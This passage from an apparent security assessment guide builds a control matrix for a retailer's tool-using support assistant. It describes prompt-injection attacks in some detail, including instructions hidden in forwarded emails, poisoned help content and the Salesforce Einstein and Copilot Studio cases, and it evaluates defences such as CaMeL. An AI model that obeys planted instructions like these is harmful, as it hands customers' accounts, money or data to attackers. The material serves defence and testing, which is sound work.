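The assessor next builds the control matrix, a table that records what would stop each of the eleven classes of attack and how anyone would know. Each row covers one class and lists the control, the claim, a design test, an operating record, an owner and the remaining risk, which is the harm still possible with the tested controls in place.

The matrix gives the control one cell and the evidence for it two because the strength of a control and the evidence for it are separate matters. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020), the catalogue that US federal agencies use, considers both the strength of a control's mechanism and how much confidence people can have in it. The retailer would fix an untested gateway check by testing it, and a well-documented filter that misses one attack in ten by building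 something better.

### The complete matrix

In the retailer's matrix, E marks an enforced control and P marks a probabilistic one. The "verified customer" is the account signed in to web chat. For email, it is the account whose address passed the mail system's sender check.

| | Attack class | Control | Claim | Design test | Operating record | Owner | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
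| 1 | Acting on someone else's account | E: ownership check (the tool gateway compares the account in the call with the verified customer's) | No refund or address change reaches another customer's account | As customer A, send calls for customer B; repeat in anonymous chat and by email | Account changes and refunds, matched with gateway decisions | Gateway lead | A thief with the customer's password passes as the customer |
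| 2 | Talking the assistant into an action outside policy | E: gateway limits on automatic refunds ($50 each, two per customer in 30 days, 100 a day in all). P: returns policy in the system prompt | No automatic refund exceeds these limits | Send a refund of $50.01, a customer's third refund and the day's 101st | Daily refund count and total from the payment software | Refunds manager | False claims within the limits, up to $5,000 a day |
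| 3 | Instructions hidden in tickets, emails or attachments | E: address changes need confirmation from the old address; refunds return to the card that paid; transcripts go to the account's own address. P: filter on incoming text | Planted text cannot send money, account control or order data to an outsider | Plant text at each entry point; also send each tool call by hand | Confirmations, refund destinations, transcript recipients | Gateway lead | An unrequested refund to the customer, or a misleading reply |
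| 4 | Reading another customer's data | E: ownership check on the order-reading tool | The gateway returns an order only to the customer who placed it | As A, request B's order by number in all three channels | Order reads in the database, matched with gateway decisions | Gateway lead | A call that bypasses the gateway can read any order |
| 5 | Poisoned help content | E: action limits from row 3. P: editors check new public questions weekly | Editors remove planted content within seven days | Post harmless test questions and time their removal | None (finding) | Chief help editor | Up to a week of false answers to everyone who asks |
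| 6 | Sending data or deceptive messages out | E: mail software sends transcripts only to the account's address and strips outside links from replies | No transcript reaches another address; no emailed reply links to another site | Send a transcript call with an outside address and a reply with an outside link | Recipients and links in the mail log | Email engineer | Deceptive wording without a link, such as a false phone number |
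| 7 | Disclosure of hidden context | E: the assistant has no access to passwords, keys or staff procedures. P: prompt rule against disclosure | The context never contains a password, key or staff procedure | Search the full context of test conversations in every channel | Monthly export of the assistant's access rights | Prompt engineer | Attackers learn the $50 threshold and the tool descriptions |
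| 8 | Unsafe output shown in a browser | E: customer and staff windows show replies as plain text and block outside images | No reply runs code or loads an outside image in either window | Send harmless test code through both windows | Browser reports of blocked content | Web lead | A new window or app with different display code |
| 9 | Exhausting budget or capacity | E: limit of 20 passes through the model per conversation; daily spending cap at the supplier | No conversation exceeds 20 passes; no day's bill exceeds the cap | Run a test copy past 20 passes and past a low cap | Passes per conversation; daily bill | None (finding) | At the cap, honest customers lose the assistant too |
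| 10 | Supplier or credential compromise | E: access keys expire after 24 hours; gateway changes need two engineers | A stolen key fails within 24 hours; no engineer can change the gateway alone | Use an expired key; attempt a change with one engineer | Key log and change log | Head of security | For up to 24 hours, a thief could read any order and change any account |
| 11 | Winning a staff approval that should be refused | E: payment software requires a staff member's approval above $50. P: the employee's judgement | No refund above $50 goes out without a named employee's approval | Send a $51 refund without approval; mix false claims into the staff queue | Large refunds, matched with approvals | Support manager | An employee approves a convincing false claim |

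### Row 1: acting on someone else's account

The worst consequence in this row is a stolen account. An attacker can keep rewording a request until one version gets past the model, so the retailer can't rely on the model to prevent the theft. The most important rule of the matrix is therefore that every serious consequence needs at least one enforced control. A consequence is serious if the retailer could not easily reverse or cap the harm, as with a lost account, leaked order data or an unlimited number of refunds.

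The ownership check meets the rule. The system prompt also contains an instruction never to change another customer's email address, but the assessor leaves it out of the row because the claim would be just as true without it.

This claim covers refunds as well as the email addresses in the earlier claim. The tester therefore sends hostile calls for two tools in three channels, six in all, and checks the business systems for the results. A single refund on B's order or changed address on B's account refutes the claim. As in the earlier test, the tester also sends a few calls that the gateway should allow.

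The assessor needs two sources for the operating record, written by different software, because the gateway's log can only show the calls that went through the gateway. If the account database shows 31 address changes by the assistant's service account in a week and the gateway approved only 30, something changed an address by another route, and the owner has to find out what it was.

The remaining risk is that someone who has stolen a customer's password can sign in, and the gateway will treat them as the customer. The ownership check isn't meant to prevent this, but the confirmation in row 3 does stop the thief from changing the account's email address, unless they can also read the customer's email.

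### Row 3: instructions hidden in a ticket

Suppose a customer forwards an email that appears to be from a courier and asks the retailer whether it is genuine. The customer hasn't noticed that the email also contains instructions for the assistant, written in white on a white background below the visible text.

The ownership check doesn't help here because the email really comes from the customer, so any tool call will be for the right account. The assessor has to assume that the model follows the planted text and examine the six tools one at a time.

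- **Change an email address:** The gateway refuses, because the message came by email. If the customer had pasted the text into a signed-in chat, the gateway would allow the call, but the account system would first send a confirmation link to the old address.
- **Email a transcript:** The transcript goes to the customer, because the tool sends only to the address on the account.
- **Pay a refund:** The money returns to the card that paid for the order. The retailer may lose up to $50, or $100 if the text triggers two refunds, but the attacker gains nothing.
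- **Read an order:** The gateway returns only the customer's own orders, and the reply goes to the customer.
- **Search the help articles:** The search changes nothing, though it may bring more planted text into the context.
- **Hand over to staff:** The planted text reaches an employee, which row 11 covers.

The attacker gets no money, account or data. The remaining harms are an unrequested refund and a reply that may mislead the customer, for example by confirming that the courier's email is genuine. The misleading reply is more worrying, and only the filter on incoming text offers any protection against it.

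The filter is a second language model that looks for planted instructions. The assessor should count controls that fail for the same reason as one control. If the retailer's engineers suggest adding a line to the system prompt that tells the assistant to ignore instructions in emails, that line and the filter count as one, because both depend on a language model recognising the attacker's text as an attack.

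The arithmetic shows how much this matters. The chance that an attack gets past both is

P(filter misses it) × P(assistant obeys it, given that the filter missed it)

Suppose the filter misses one attack in 100, and the assistant also obeys one in 100. If the two failures were unrelated, one attack in 10,000 would succeed. But text disguised well enough to get past the filter is probably also harder for the assistant to recognise as an attack. If the assistant obeys half of what the filter misses, one attack in 200 succeeds, which is 50 times as many. The retailer could measure the real figure by testing the assistant with the attacks that got past the filter. Until it has done so, it shouldn't count the second control as reducing the risk.

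### Shared controls and empty cells

Enforced controls can fail together as well. The ownership check and the refund limits both run in the gateway. If an engineer connects a new feature directly to the payment software, the feature bypasses both, so they count as one control against a bypass. The rule that refunds return to the card that paid is part of the payment software and would still apply, as two-factor authentication did in the Instagram case.

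One control may serve several rows, but each row needs its own test. The ownership check appears in rows 1 and 4. A programmer could easily have attached it to the tools that change something but not to the one that only reads. Every test in row 1 would then pass even though a stranger could read other people's orders. The transcript restriction in rows 3 and 6 also needs two tests. In row 6 the attacker openly asks for an outside address, while in row 3 the request comes from text planted in somebody else's case and may go through different code.

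The assessor reports an empty cell as a finding, along with the failed tests. In row 5, the editors say they check new questions every week, and they may well do so, but they keep no record, so nobody could tell if they skipped a week. The retailer could log the checks, or it could go further and enforce them by keeping public questions out of the search until an editor has approved them.

The engineer who set the spending cap in row 9 has moved to another team. The cap still works, but nobody would raise it for the holiday season or investigate if spending reached it overnight.

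The assessor can enter "Not applicable" if they give a reason. A control counts only once it is running, so the assessor enters a planned control as a finding with a due date.

Some consequences have no good enforced control. For example, no code can reliably tell a false sentence about delivery times from a true one. When such a consequence is serious, the retailer can remove the feature that makes it possible, as with the unapproved questions, or limit how many people it can affect. If neither option is acceptable, a named manager has to accept the risk in writing.

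### How NIST's assessors gather evidence

Much of the matrix's method comes from SP 800-53A, NIST's handbook for assessing the controls in its catalogue. NIST (2022) published the current edition in January 2022 and patched it in November 2023, so it is older than most support assistants that act through tools, but the method still carries over well. The claims in the matrix serve the same purpose as the handbook's determination statements, which NIST describes as more granular parts of a control that an assessor can check separately.

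An assessor can gather evidence by examining, interviewing and testing. For the ownership check, examining means reading the gateway's code, settings and logs. Interviewing means asking the engineers how it works and what happens when the login system is down. Testing means sending the call for customer B's account and comparing the result with what should happen.

An interview is poor evidence that code works, because people describe what they meant to build. But it is often the only way to learn about something nobody wrote down. For example, an engineer may mention a maintenance script that changes addresses directly in the database and does not appear in the design documents or the gateway's logs.

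NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview* explains how to turn the three methods into a work plan. Each determination statement gets at least one step, and each step has a depth and a coverage. Coverage is how many objects the assessor looks at. Depth for a document ranges from "review", a quick reading for obvious errors and omissions, to "analyze", a thorough reading that gives grounds for confidence. The retailer's assessor might only review the help editors' weekly routine but should analyse the gateway code, because many rows depend on it.

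The overview also identifies precursor controls, which the assessor should check first because later checks depend on their results. For the example assistant, the login system comes before the ownership check, which compares the account in a call with the one the login system reports. If the login system reports the wrong account, the comparison is useless. NIST still suggests using the worked cases as a model, although they match an old edition of the catalogue and the group that wrote them has disbanded.

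NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), the public draft of the current handbook, describes an assessment as establishing how far controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. The design test covers implementation, and the operating record covers operation. Assessors can easily overlook the outcome, because a control may run perfectly while the harm happens by another route. The matrix includes a remaining risk column so that they consider it.

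### Where to find candidate controls

The assessor can take controls from *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE report by Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025). It links threats to AI systems with controls in the SP 800-53 catalogue and techniques in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, and marks 100 controls as relevant to AI. For each threat, a table lists controls under four parts of the system (the infrastructure, the AI software, the model and the data) and describes the risk that remains.

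Their rows on prompt injection support the rule about enforced controls. For both direct and indirect injection, the model column is empty. The controls they recommend belong to the surrounding software and infrastructure, and include access enforcement, least privilege (giving each account only the access it needs), input checks, and monitoring. The reason, given in the column on remaining risk, is that a model's responses to prompts can't be scrutinized the way ordinary software can, so prompts that don't look malicious may exploit unknown flaws.

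Kressel and colleagues recommend authorisation in downstream systems as one of several controls against excessive agency. For the retailer, the account and payment software would also check whether each call is allowed, instead of accepting whatever the service account sends. This would help most in rows 4 and 10, where protection depends almost entirely on the gateway and the secrecy of one key.

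They also recommend human approval for all actions. At the retailer, this would raise human refund approvals from about ten a day to 80. People who approve 80 small refunds a day may soon stop reading them, so the retailer has a reasonable case for keeping automatic refunds, provided the limits in row 2 hold.

A supplier and its customer share responsibility for a hybrid control, such as the spending cap in row 9. The model supplier provides and applies the cap, but the retailer has to choose the amount and watch the bill. Each can easily assume that the other is handling it, which may be why the row has no owner.

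*SAFE-AI* has a table of controls, but the assessor has to turn them into testable claims. For attacks that run up the bill, it says that protection against denial of service "somewhat" mitigates the risk and that some cost or loss of quality will remain. No test could refute that, so the assessor has to add numbers to the control, such as 20 passes per conversation.

NIST is preparing its own guidance, as overlays that adapt the SP 800-53 catalogue to particular uses of AI, but none of it is ready for the retailer. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, it moved the target for the first two volumes, an overview and one on predictive AI, to the quarter ending 30 June (NIST, 2026). The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists no draft of either, and its latest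 entry, from 20 October 2026, reports only the change of name. The volumes most relevant to a support assistant, on generative AI and on agents, are third and fifth in the planned order, and NIST intends to finish the series in 2027.

On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new version of its attack taxonomy that focuses on agents, with comments open until 18 December. The plan is to build each overlay by matching attacks in the taxonomy with controls, though the January outline still refers to the 2025 edition. The retailer can use the draft to check its attack classes but should expect the details to change.

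The January outline also shows that each overlay entry will list the control, the stages of the AI's life at which it applies, any assumptions, the adaptations for AI and the attack it counters. NIST assumes that the organisation already runs the full set of controls for a moderate-impact system, including those unrelated to AI, but many retailers don't. A company that copied only the AI entries could end up with careful rules for its model but no reliable process for removing the accounts of people who have left.

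### An assurance case for one claim

The matrix has no column for assumptions and doesn't show how the claims in different rows combine. An assurance case records the assumptions and connects the claims. NIST's glossary reproduces the handbook's definition of an assurance case as organised arguments, supported by evidence, that particular claims about a system are true. A second definition in the glossary, from an international standard, adds that the assumptions must be explicit. Assurance cases are well established in software engineering, and *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* (Rhodes, Boland and colleagues, 2010) presented them as an evidence-based approach to assurance.

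Suppose the retailer wants to claim that nobody can take over a customer's account by getting the assistant to change the email address on the account. The argument needs four premises.

1. The assistant can change an address only through the tool gateway.
2. The gateway rejects the change unless the account is signed in to that web chat.
3. The account system completes the change only after someone follows a link sent to the old address.
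4. Only the customer can read mail at the old address.

If all four premises are true, the customer has agreed to every address change that the assistant makes, and the claim follows. Row 1 contains the evidence for premise 2, and row 3 contains the evidence for premise 3. The matrix has no design test for the other two premises.

A premise like Premise 1 failed at Meta, where the bug was in a separate code path. The assessor can test Premise 1 by listing every program and account with permission to change an address and checking which of them the assistant can reach. The weekly comparison in row 1 gives some further support because a change made by another route would show up as a mismatch, though only after the damage was done.

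Premise 4 is an assumption, and it is sometimes false. People often change their email address because they have lost access to the old one. These customers can't follow the link, so the assistant hands them over to an employee, who checks their identity and changes the address by hand. An attacker can also claim to have lost access. Row 11 covers only refunds, so no row covers an attacker who persuades an employee to change an address. The claim is still technically true, because the employee makes the change, but the customer has lost the account. The assessor should add address changes to row 11, with their own control and test.

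A full assurance case for all eleven rows would be long, and few people would read it. A reasonable compromise is to write one for each of the two or three worst consequences and rely on the matrix for the rest.

### The risk of filling cells for their own sake

One objection to a table like this is that it encourages people to fill in cells whether or not the system gets safer. Excluding the attack classes, 64 of the 66 cells in the retailer's matrix are full, so a manager could report that the assistant's security is 97% complete. Yet row 5, which has an empty cell, is much less dangerous than row 10, which has none. In row 10, a thief with a stolen key could read any order and change any customer's account for up to 24 hours.

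The objection is fair. NIST evidently knows the problem, since the announcement of the draft handbook opens by warning that control assessments are "not about checklists, simple pass/fail results, or generating paperwork". Yet assessors who follow the handbook still mark each determination statement satisfied or "other than satisfied", according to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5 2.4.3*. *SAFE-AI* goes further toward a checklist by giving interview questions with the expected answers. The report is public, so a control's owner can read those answers before the interview. OWASP's *General controls* says that companies whose security programmes are built around lists of controls also need a way to show that they have reduced the risks enough, because new laws such as the EU's AI Act can depend more on outcomes.

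Several parts of the method discourage box-ticking. The retailer should rank the rows by remaining risk and never publish a percentage of filled cells. Row 10 then comes first, and the obvious remedy is to reduce the service account's permissions. The claims describe results in the business systems, such as a changed address or a refund, which are harder to fake than the existence of a policy. Someone other than the control's owner should run the design test.

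The best way to catch tests that would pass whatever the retailer had built is to run each test again with the control switched off, in a copy of the system that holds no real customer data. If the call for customer B's account succeeds without the ownership check and fails with it, the check works. If the call fails both times, either some other control is stopping it or the test is broken, and the assessor has learned nothing about the ownership check. The second run takes perhaps an hour per row.

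None of this helps if an attack class is missing from the table or if the retailer chooses claims that are too easy to meet. For example, the owner of row 5 could have proposed "Editors check new public questions every week", which would be true even in a month when they missed every planted question.

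## Checking identity and tool permissions

Most of the enforced controls in the matrix are in the tool gateway or the business systems behind it. The assessor checks them one tool at a time, because the same gateway can have strict controls on refunds but weak ones on access to transcripts.

### Five questions for each tool

A tool call carries arguments, the details that specify which order, how much or which address. For each tool, the assessor asks whose authority the call uses, which arguments the model may choose, which the server must fix, what limits apply, and whether anyone can undo the result. The retailer should aim for these answers:

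| Tool | Authority | Model may choose | Server must fix | Limit | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search help articles | A read-only account | Search words | Which content is searchable | 20 passes per conversation | Nothing to undo |
| Read an order | The customer's | Which of the customer's orders | The customer | The customer's own orders | No |
| Pay a refund | A refund-only account; above $50, the approving employee's | Order line, reason | Price, card | $50 each, two per customer in 30 days, 100 a day | Rarely |
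| Change an email address | The customer's | New address | Account, destination of the confirmation link | One request a day | Only until someone uses the new address to reset the password |
| Email a transcript | The customer's | Nothing | Conversation, recipient | One per conversation | No |
| Hand over to staff | A handover-only account | Summary | Conversation attached | One open handover per conversation | Yes |

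The retailer falls short on authority, because the acting identity for all six tools is still the one service account.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a disclosure, like a payment, can be hard to reverse. It suggests comparing agents by the worst outcome each can cause before someone else has to make a decision.

The same guide describes an action that limits on arguments would miss. An agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may be permitted, but renewing it means signing a contract, which is outside the agent's task. For the same reason, the retailer asks customers to confirm even the address changes that the gateway allows.

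### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its broad permissions at the prompting of someone who lacks them. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic case. A compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory. It also let users choose a file for its debugging output. When a user chose the billing file in that directory, the compiler overwrote it.

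Write Priv(*X*) for the set of actions *X* has a right to perform. A deputy *D* is confused when a request from a user *U* causes *D* to perform an action *p* such that

*p* ∉ Priv(*U*) and *p* ∈ Priv(*D*)

In row 4 of the matrix, *U* is customer A, *D* is the assistant and *p* is reading customer B's order. The definition doesn't require trickery, so an assistant with a powerful account also becomes a confused deputy when an honest customer mistypes an order number and sees somebody else's purchases.

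David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, but the retailer can still set the permissions that the model's calls use. The compiler could have opened the user's file with the user's own permissions. Similarly, the order database can process the model's requests with the customer's permissions.

*Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede's poster at the DEF CON 34 conference in 2026, describes a month of testing two assistants that employees used in the workplace chat program Slack. The assistants acted through service accounts with excessive rights instead of using the permissions of the person asking. In threads with several participants, the testers also obtained other employees' Gmail and Zoom data. Access to the code-hosting site GitHub continued after a user had disconnected it.

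The other case is Zenity's 2025 demonstration on a replica agent. CX Today identifies the original as a McKinsey customer-service agent, which Microsoft had presented as an example of what Copilot Studio could build. The researchers could extract the replica's records because it answered strangers and had access to every record. According to *Pwn the Enterprise*, the researchers' own account, Microsoft blocked the injection and paid an $8,000 bounty, but any new wording that worked would expose the same records unless the agent's access was also reduced.

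The same account describes an attack on Einstein, Salesforce's assistant, that checking the user's permissions would not have stopped. The researchers submitted false support cases through a public web form. When a sales representative asked about open cases, Einstein followed instructions planted in the false ones and changed the email address on every contact record. Einstein was working in the representative's session, so the attacker had the rights of someone allowed to edit those records.

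### The email-change tool in two designs

Suppose the retailer's engineers write the tool with two arguments, the account number and the new address, and the model fills in both. The service account has permission to change any customer's record, so the account number the model outputs determines whose address changes. The ownership check in the matrix would catch a wrong number, but only if it works in every channel.

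In a safer design, the model passes only the new email address to the tool. The gateway takes the account from the login system's record of who is signed in, so the model can't choose the wrong one. The account system sends a confirmation link to the address already on file, because a link to the new address would prove only that the person asking can read their own mail, as the Instagram attackers could.

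The gateway check fits in a few lines:

```
change_email(call, session):
    on any error:                               refuse
    if session.channel is not web chat:         refuse
    if session.account is missing:              refuse
    if call has any argument but new_address:   refuse
    if new_address is not one valid address:    refuse
    if session.account made a request today:    refuse

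    account_system.request_change(session.account, new_address)
    # emails a link to the address on file;
    # changes nothing until someone follows it
```

The login and chat software fill in `session`, and nothing in the conversation can change it. The gateway's log should also record any account number submitted in a call.

| Call that reaches the gateway | Result |
|---|---|
| Customer A is signed in; the call contains only a new address | Allowed; the link goes to A's current address |
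| A is signed in; the call also names B's account | Refused: extra argument |
| Anonymous chat; the call contains only a new address | Refused: no account |
| Email from A's verified address | Refused: wrong channel |
| A is signed in; the field contains two addresses | Refused: not one valid address |
| A is signed in and makes a second request that day | Refused: daily limit |
| A is signed in, but the login system stops responding | Refused: error |
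| A is signed in; planted text supplied the new address | Allowed; nothing changes unless A follows the link |

The last call is identical to the first, so the gateway can't distinguish them. The link protects A here, as long as the email clearly shows the new address and A reads it.

### Testing the gateway without the model

As in the earlier two-account test, the tester writes each of these calls by hand and sends it straight to the gateway in a test copy of the system. If the tester went through the model and the address stayed the same, the tester couldn't tell whether the gateway had blocked the call or the model had never made it. Direct tests also take seconds, so the retailer can repeat them whenever an engineer changes the gateway.

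Software for building agents does not necessarily check the values in a tool call against a policy before running it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three restrict which tools a model can call, but none of them performs this check by default.

Mellafe Zuvic then sent a fixed call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's default code carried it out on a mock payment system. A gateway with a list of the merchant's verified accounts refused the same call. The system's operators must write that list themselves, because an attacker who could corrupt the call could also corrupt a list compiled by a model.

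The gateway also refused 48 altered or malformed calls and allowed ten legitimate ones. Earlier testing had shown that a previous version, which rejected amounts above the ceiling, accepted the special software value "not a number" because it is never greater than anything. The corrected check accepts only a finite number between zero and the ceiling. The author ran these tests on their own gateway, but the retailer can copy the method, including the unusual values.

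An agent can pass all its tests even when they miss most of the policy. In one run of *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems build agents, a system built a retail support agent and checked it with ten tests of its own. The agent passed all ten but failed two fifths of the benchmark's hidden tests, on parts of the policy that the ten did not cover.

In the pseudocode above, the gateway can refuse a call for six reasons, so the tester needs at least six bad calls, each with only one thing wrong. A call from anonymous chat that also names B's account would be a poor test, because the gateway would refuse it for the missing sign-in even if the check for extra arguments were broken.

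### Limits on refunds

The refund tool has several limits because each blocks a different abuse. The limit of two refunds per customer in 30 days prevents someone from collecting $400 as eight payments of $50. The daily limit of 100 refunds restricts an attacker with many accounts. The attacker would need 50 accounts to reach that limit for one day, and 1,500 accounts to reach it every day for 30 days and collect $150,000.

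The retailer could reduce that sum by also capping the daily total of automatic refunds. An average day has 70 of these refunds, which cost at most $3,500. A $3,500 cap would not affect an average day, and it would cut the worst month to $105,000. Refunds beyond the cap should go to staff instead of failing, because otherwise an attacker could use up the allowance and block refunds for honest customers.

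The model doesn't need to choose the refund amount. If it specifies the order line, the payment software can look up what the customer paid and subtract any earlier refund.

A single test call will not reveal every flaw in a limit on the number of refunds. If a customer has one refund left, the tester should send two calls at the same time, because a gateway that checks the count for both calls before recording either payment will allow both. A limit of two refunds per 30 days can also fail if the code counts by calendar month, because a customer can then collect two refunds on 30 November and two more on 1 December.

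The tester should also send the same refund request twice, as software does when it retries after a timeout. If trusted code attaches a unique reference, called an idempotency key, to each refund, the payment software can detect the repeat and pay only once.

Code can also enforce much of a written returns policy. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes 45 coded rules for 43 tools, drawn from the retail, airline and telecom policies of a support benchmark. Software drafted the rules, and people corrected them. Two are stricter than the original policies, so a retailer that tries this should also test that legitimate requests still go through. On similar airline and retail tasks, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that when code stopped agents from breaking a rule, compliance improved and task success did not fall.

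### Fixed recipients and separate credentials

The transcript tool needs no recipient argument, since the mail software can take the address from the account. But if an attacker changes that address first, the transcript will go to the attacker. OpenAI recommends testing tools in combination as well as alone, and the address-change and transcript tools are an obvious pair to test. The confirmation link should prevent this attack. The retailer could also block transcripts for a day after any address change.

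The retailer should then split the service account into separate credentials. The credential for searching help articles should not be able to move money, and the one for address changes should be able to request a change but not complete it. For orders, the login system can issue a token that works for one customer and expires after an hour. The order database would return only that customer's orders, so a bug in the gateway would no longer expose every customer's orders. OpenAI recommends short-lived, narrow credentials like these.

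The change takes engineering work, and an older order system may support only one account per application. The retailer can still create separate accounts for reading and writing.

To test the separation, the tester uses each credential without going through the gateway and attempts everything that credential should not allow. Today's service account would fail this test because it would return B's order. The tester then revokes each credential and tries again, including in sessions that are already open. Stopping a task doesn't necessarily cancel a token that another system holds, and in Beede's test the GitHub access still worked after it was disconnected.

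### Anonymous visitors and email

Anonymous visitors should get only the help search and the handover to staff. Many will ask about an order and offer its number as proof of identity. The retail agent's code in *τ^τ-Bench* includes a comment that an order number "is not an identity credential". Anyone who handles the parcel may be able to read the number. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also counts opening an account based on a name alone as a violation by a support agent.

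Some customers have no account because they checked out as guests. The retailer can email a one-time code to the address on the order and ask the customer to enter it in the chat. Ordinary software must compare the codes, since an attacker could persuade a model to accept a wrong one.

A sender check on an email is evidence of where the message came from, but not of who wrote its text. The forwarded courier email in row 3, for example, came from the customer's real address. David C quotes a strict rule for such cases, under which a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes. If this rule were applied literally, an assistant that reads email from the public could do almost nothing for anyone.

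The retailer goes further than this and lets a verified customer get order details and small refunds by email. That is defensible as long as replies go only to the account's own address and refunds go only to the card used for the purchase. The tester should send one message with a reply-to address that differs from the account's and another with a stranger copied in, then check whether order details reach anyone but the customer.

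### Keeping outside text from choosing actions

These controls do not solve the problem from the Einstein case, where an outsider used text to steer actions that the user was authorized to take. Several proposals from 2025 address this problem through the agent's design.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of these three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as human approval.

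The example assistant has all three. In anonymous chat, the retailer can remove access to private data. For signed-in customers, it has to restrict the actions, and Meta accepts restrictions such as sending messages only to trusted recipients. The transcript tool meets that standard, and so does the address change, which waits for the customer. Automatic refunds probably don't, because planted text could still trigger one, even if the money only returned to the customer's card. To comply strictly, the retailer would have to send every refund to staff.

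Meta illustrates the rule with examples but gives no test results. It says the rule doesn't replace least privilege or cover misinformation in an agent's answers. The rule is most useful as a quick way to find sessions that need a closer look.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a stricter principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They describe six designs:

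| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Request any action on the list | Requests that nobody foresaw fail |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Alter the content of a planned call | The model can't add a step when it finds something new |
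| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about that document | The task has to split into separate pieces |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools without seeing outside text; another reads the text and has no tools | Falsify what the reading model extracts | The planner can't react to what the text says |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a complete program, which calls tools and reading models | Falsify values that the program uses | The program must anticipate every case |
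| Context minimisation | Software deletes the customer's message before the model writes up the result | Influence the query made from the message | The reply can't take up details of the message |

Plan-then-execute would suit the broken lamp case. The model reads only the customer's message before committing to a plan to check the returns policy, read the order and pay a refund if the policy allows it. A delivery note with planted instructions can't add an address change to that plan. But if the order shows a replacement is already on its way, the plan may have no step for that.

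The guarantees follow from the designs, and the paper supports them with ten case studies, not measurements. For one case, a furniture retailer's chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector and context minimisation. They assume the chatbot's search returns only internal material, so they consider planted instructions in the search results a low risk. The example assistant also searches public questions, so its retailer can't make that assumption.

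### CaMeL's guarantee and its price

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is the best-known version of code-then-execute. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A privileged model sees the user's request but no outside data, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. To get information from outside text, the program calls a quarantined model, which has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy written as ordinary code checks those labels and allows or refuses the call.

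Suppose a customer asks for a refund on whichever item the courier marked as damaged. The program reads the order, uses the quarantined model to find the item in the courier's note, and calls the refund tool. A false note could lead to a refund on the wrong item, but it couldn't add a call to change the customer's address. A policy could also block any refund whose amount came from the note.

In its first tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, chat and travel tasks with planted attacks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that no attack of the kind CaMeL guards against succeeded. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times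 as many output tokens with CaMeL as without a defence.

Later tests support the security result but vary widely on how useful the agent remains. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL on 15 models that anyone can download, most of them small. Of 13,935 attacks, 20 succeeded, compared with 2,322 against undefended agents. But CaMeL also reduced the share of tasks completed without any attack from 59.4% to 24.9%, partly because many models wrote programs that didn't run.

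*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five larger commercial models in systems where one agent gives work to others. CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and the strongest models lost much less usefulness than the middling ones. In every attack that still worked, one agent passed outside text to another as part of an instruction. Sending that text through a separate data channel stopped all of these attacks. The retailer would face the same risk from these attacks if it connected the assistant to a courier's agent.

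Defences do less well in tests that use newly written attacks. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL reduced attack success from 17.5% to 2.5%, the best result of any defence tested, but its usefulness score was only 27.5%. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that nearly all the defences with near-perfect scores on earlier benchmarks perform poorly on its more realistic, changing tasks.

Narisetty and colleagues also object that researchers have mostly tested such systems on attacks chosen in advance. Twelve earlier defences, which tried to make the model resist attacks or to detect them, also looked strong until attackers adapted and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues tried one adaptive attack on Progent, a system that checks each tool call against rules. Progent had cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack did no better, succeeding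 2.6% of the time. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one adaptive attack on one small model.

CaMeL's biggest limitation for a support assistant is that it treats the user's request as trusted. The retailer's customer may be the attacker, or may paste in an attacker's text without noticing. CaMeL would therefore help with hidden instructions in order notes and help content (part of row 3, and row 5), but the gateway would still have to stop customers who lie or ask for other people's orders. CaMeL's policies also apply to only one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that these policies can't naturally express a rule such as "resolve or escalate every open ticket before finishing".

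Xu and colleagues propose a rule closer to the retailer's gateway. It blocks any call that changes something unless the user's own request states the recipient, amount or object. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the agents completed only 28.1% of tasks even without an attack.

Because the retailer has only six narrow tools, its gateway can provide much of this protection at lower cost by applying the principle behind these designs. The software that assembles the context can identify the source of each piece of text, so the gateway could block address changes for the rest of any conversation in which the model has read a public question or a delivery note. The drawback is that a customer who has just asked about returns would have to open a new chat to change her address.

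### What the Agent Control Standard adds

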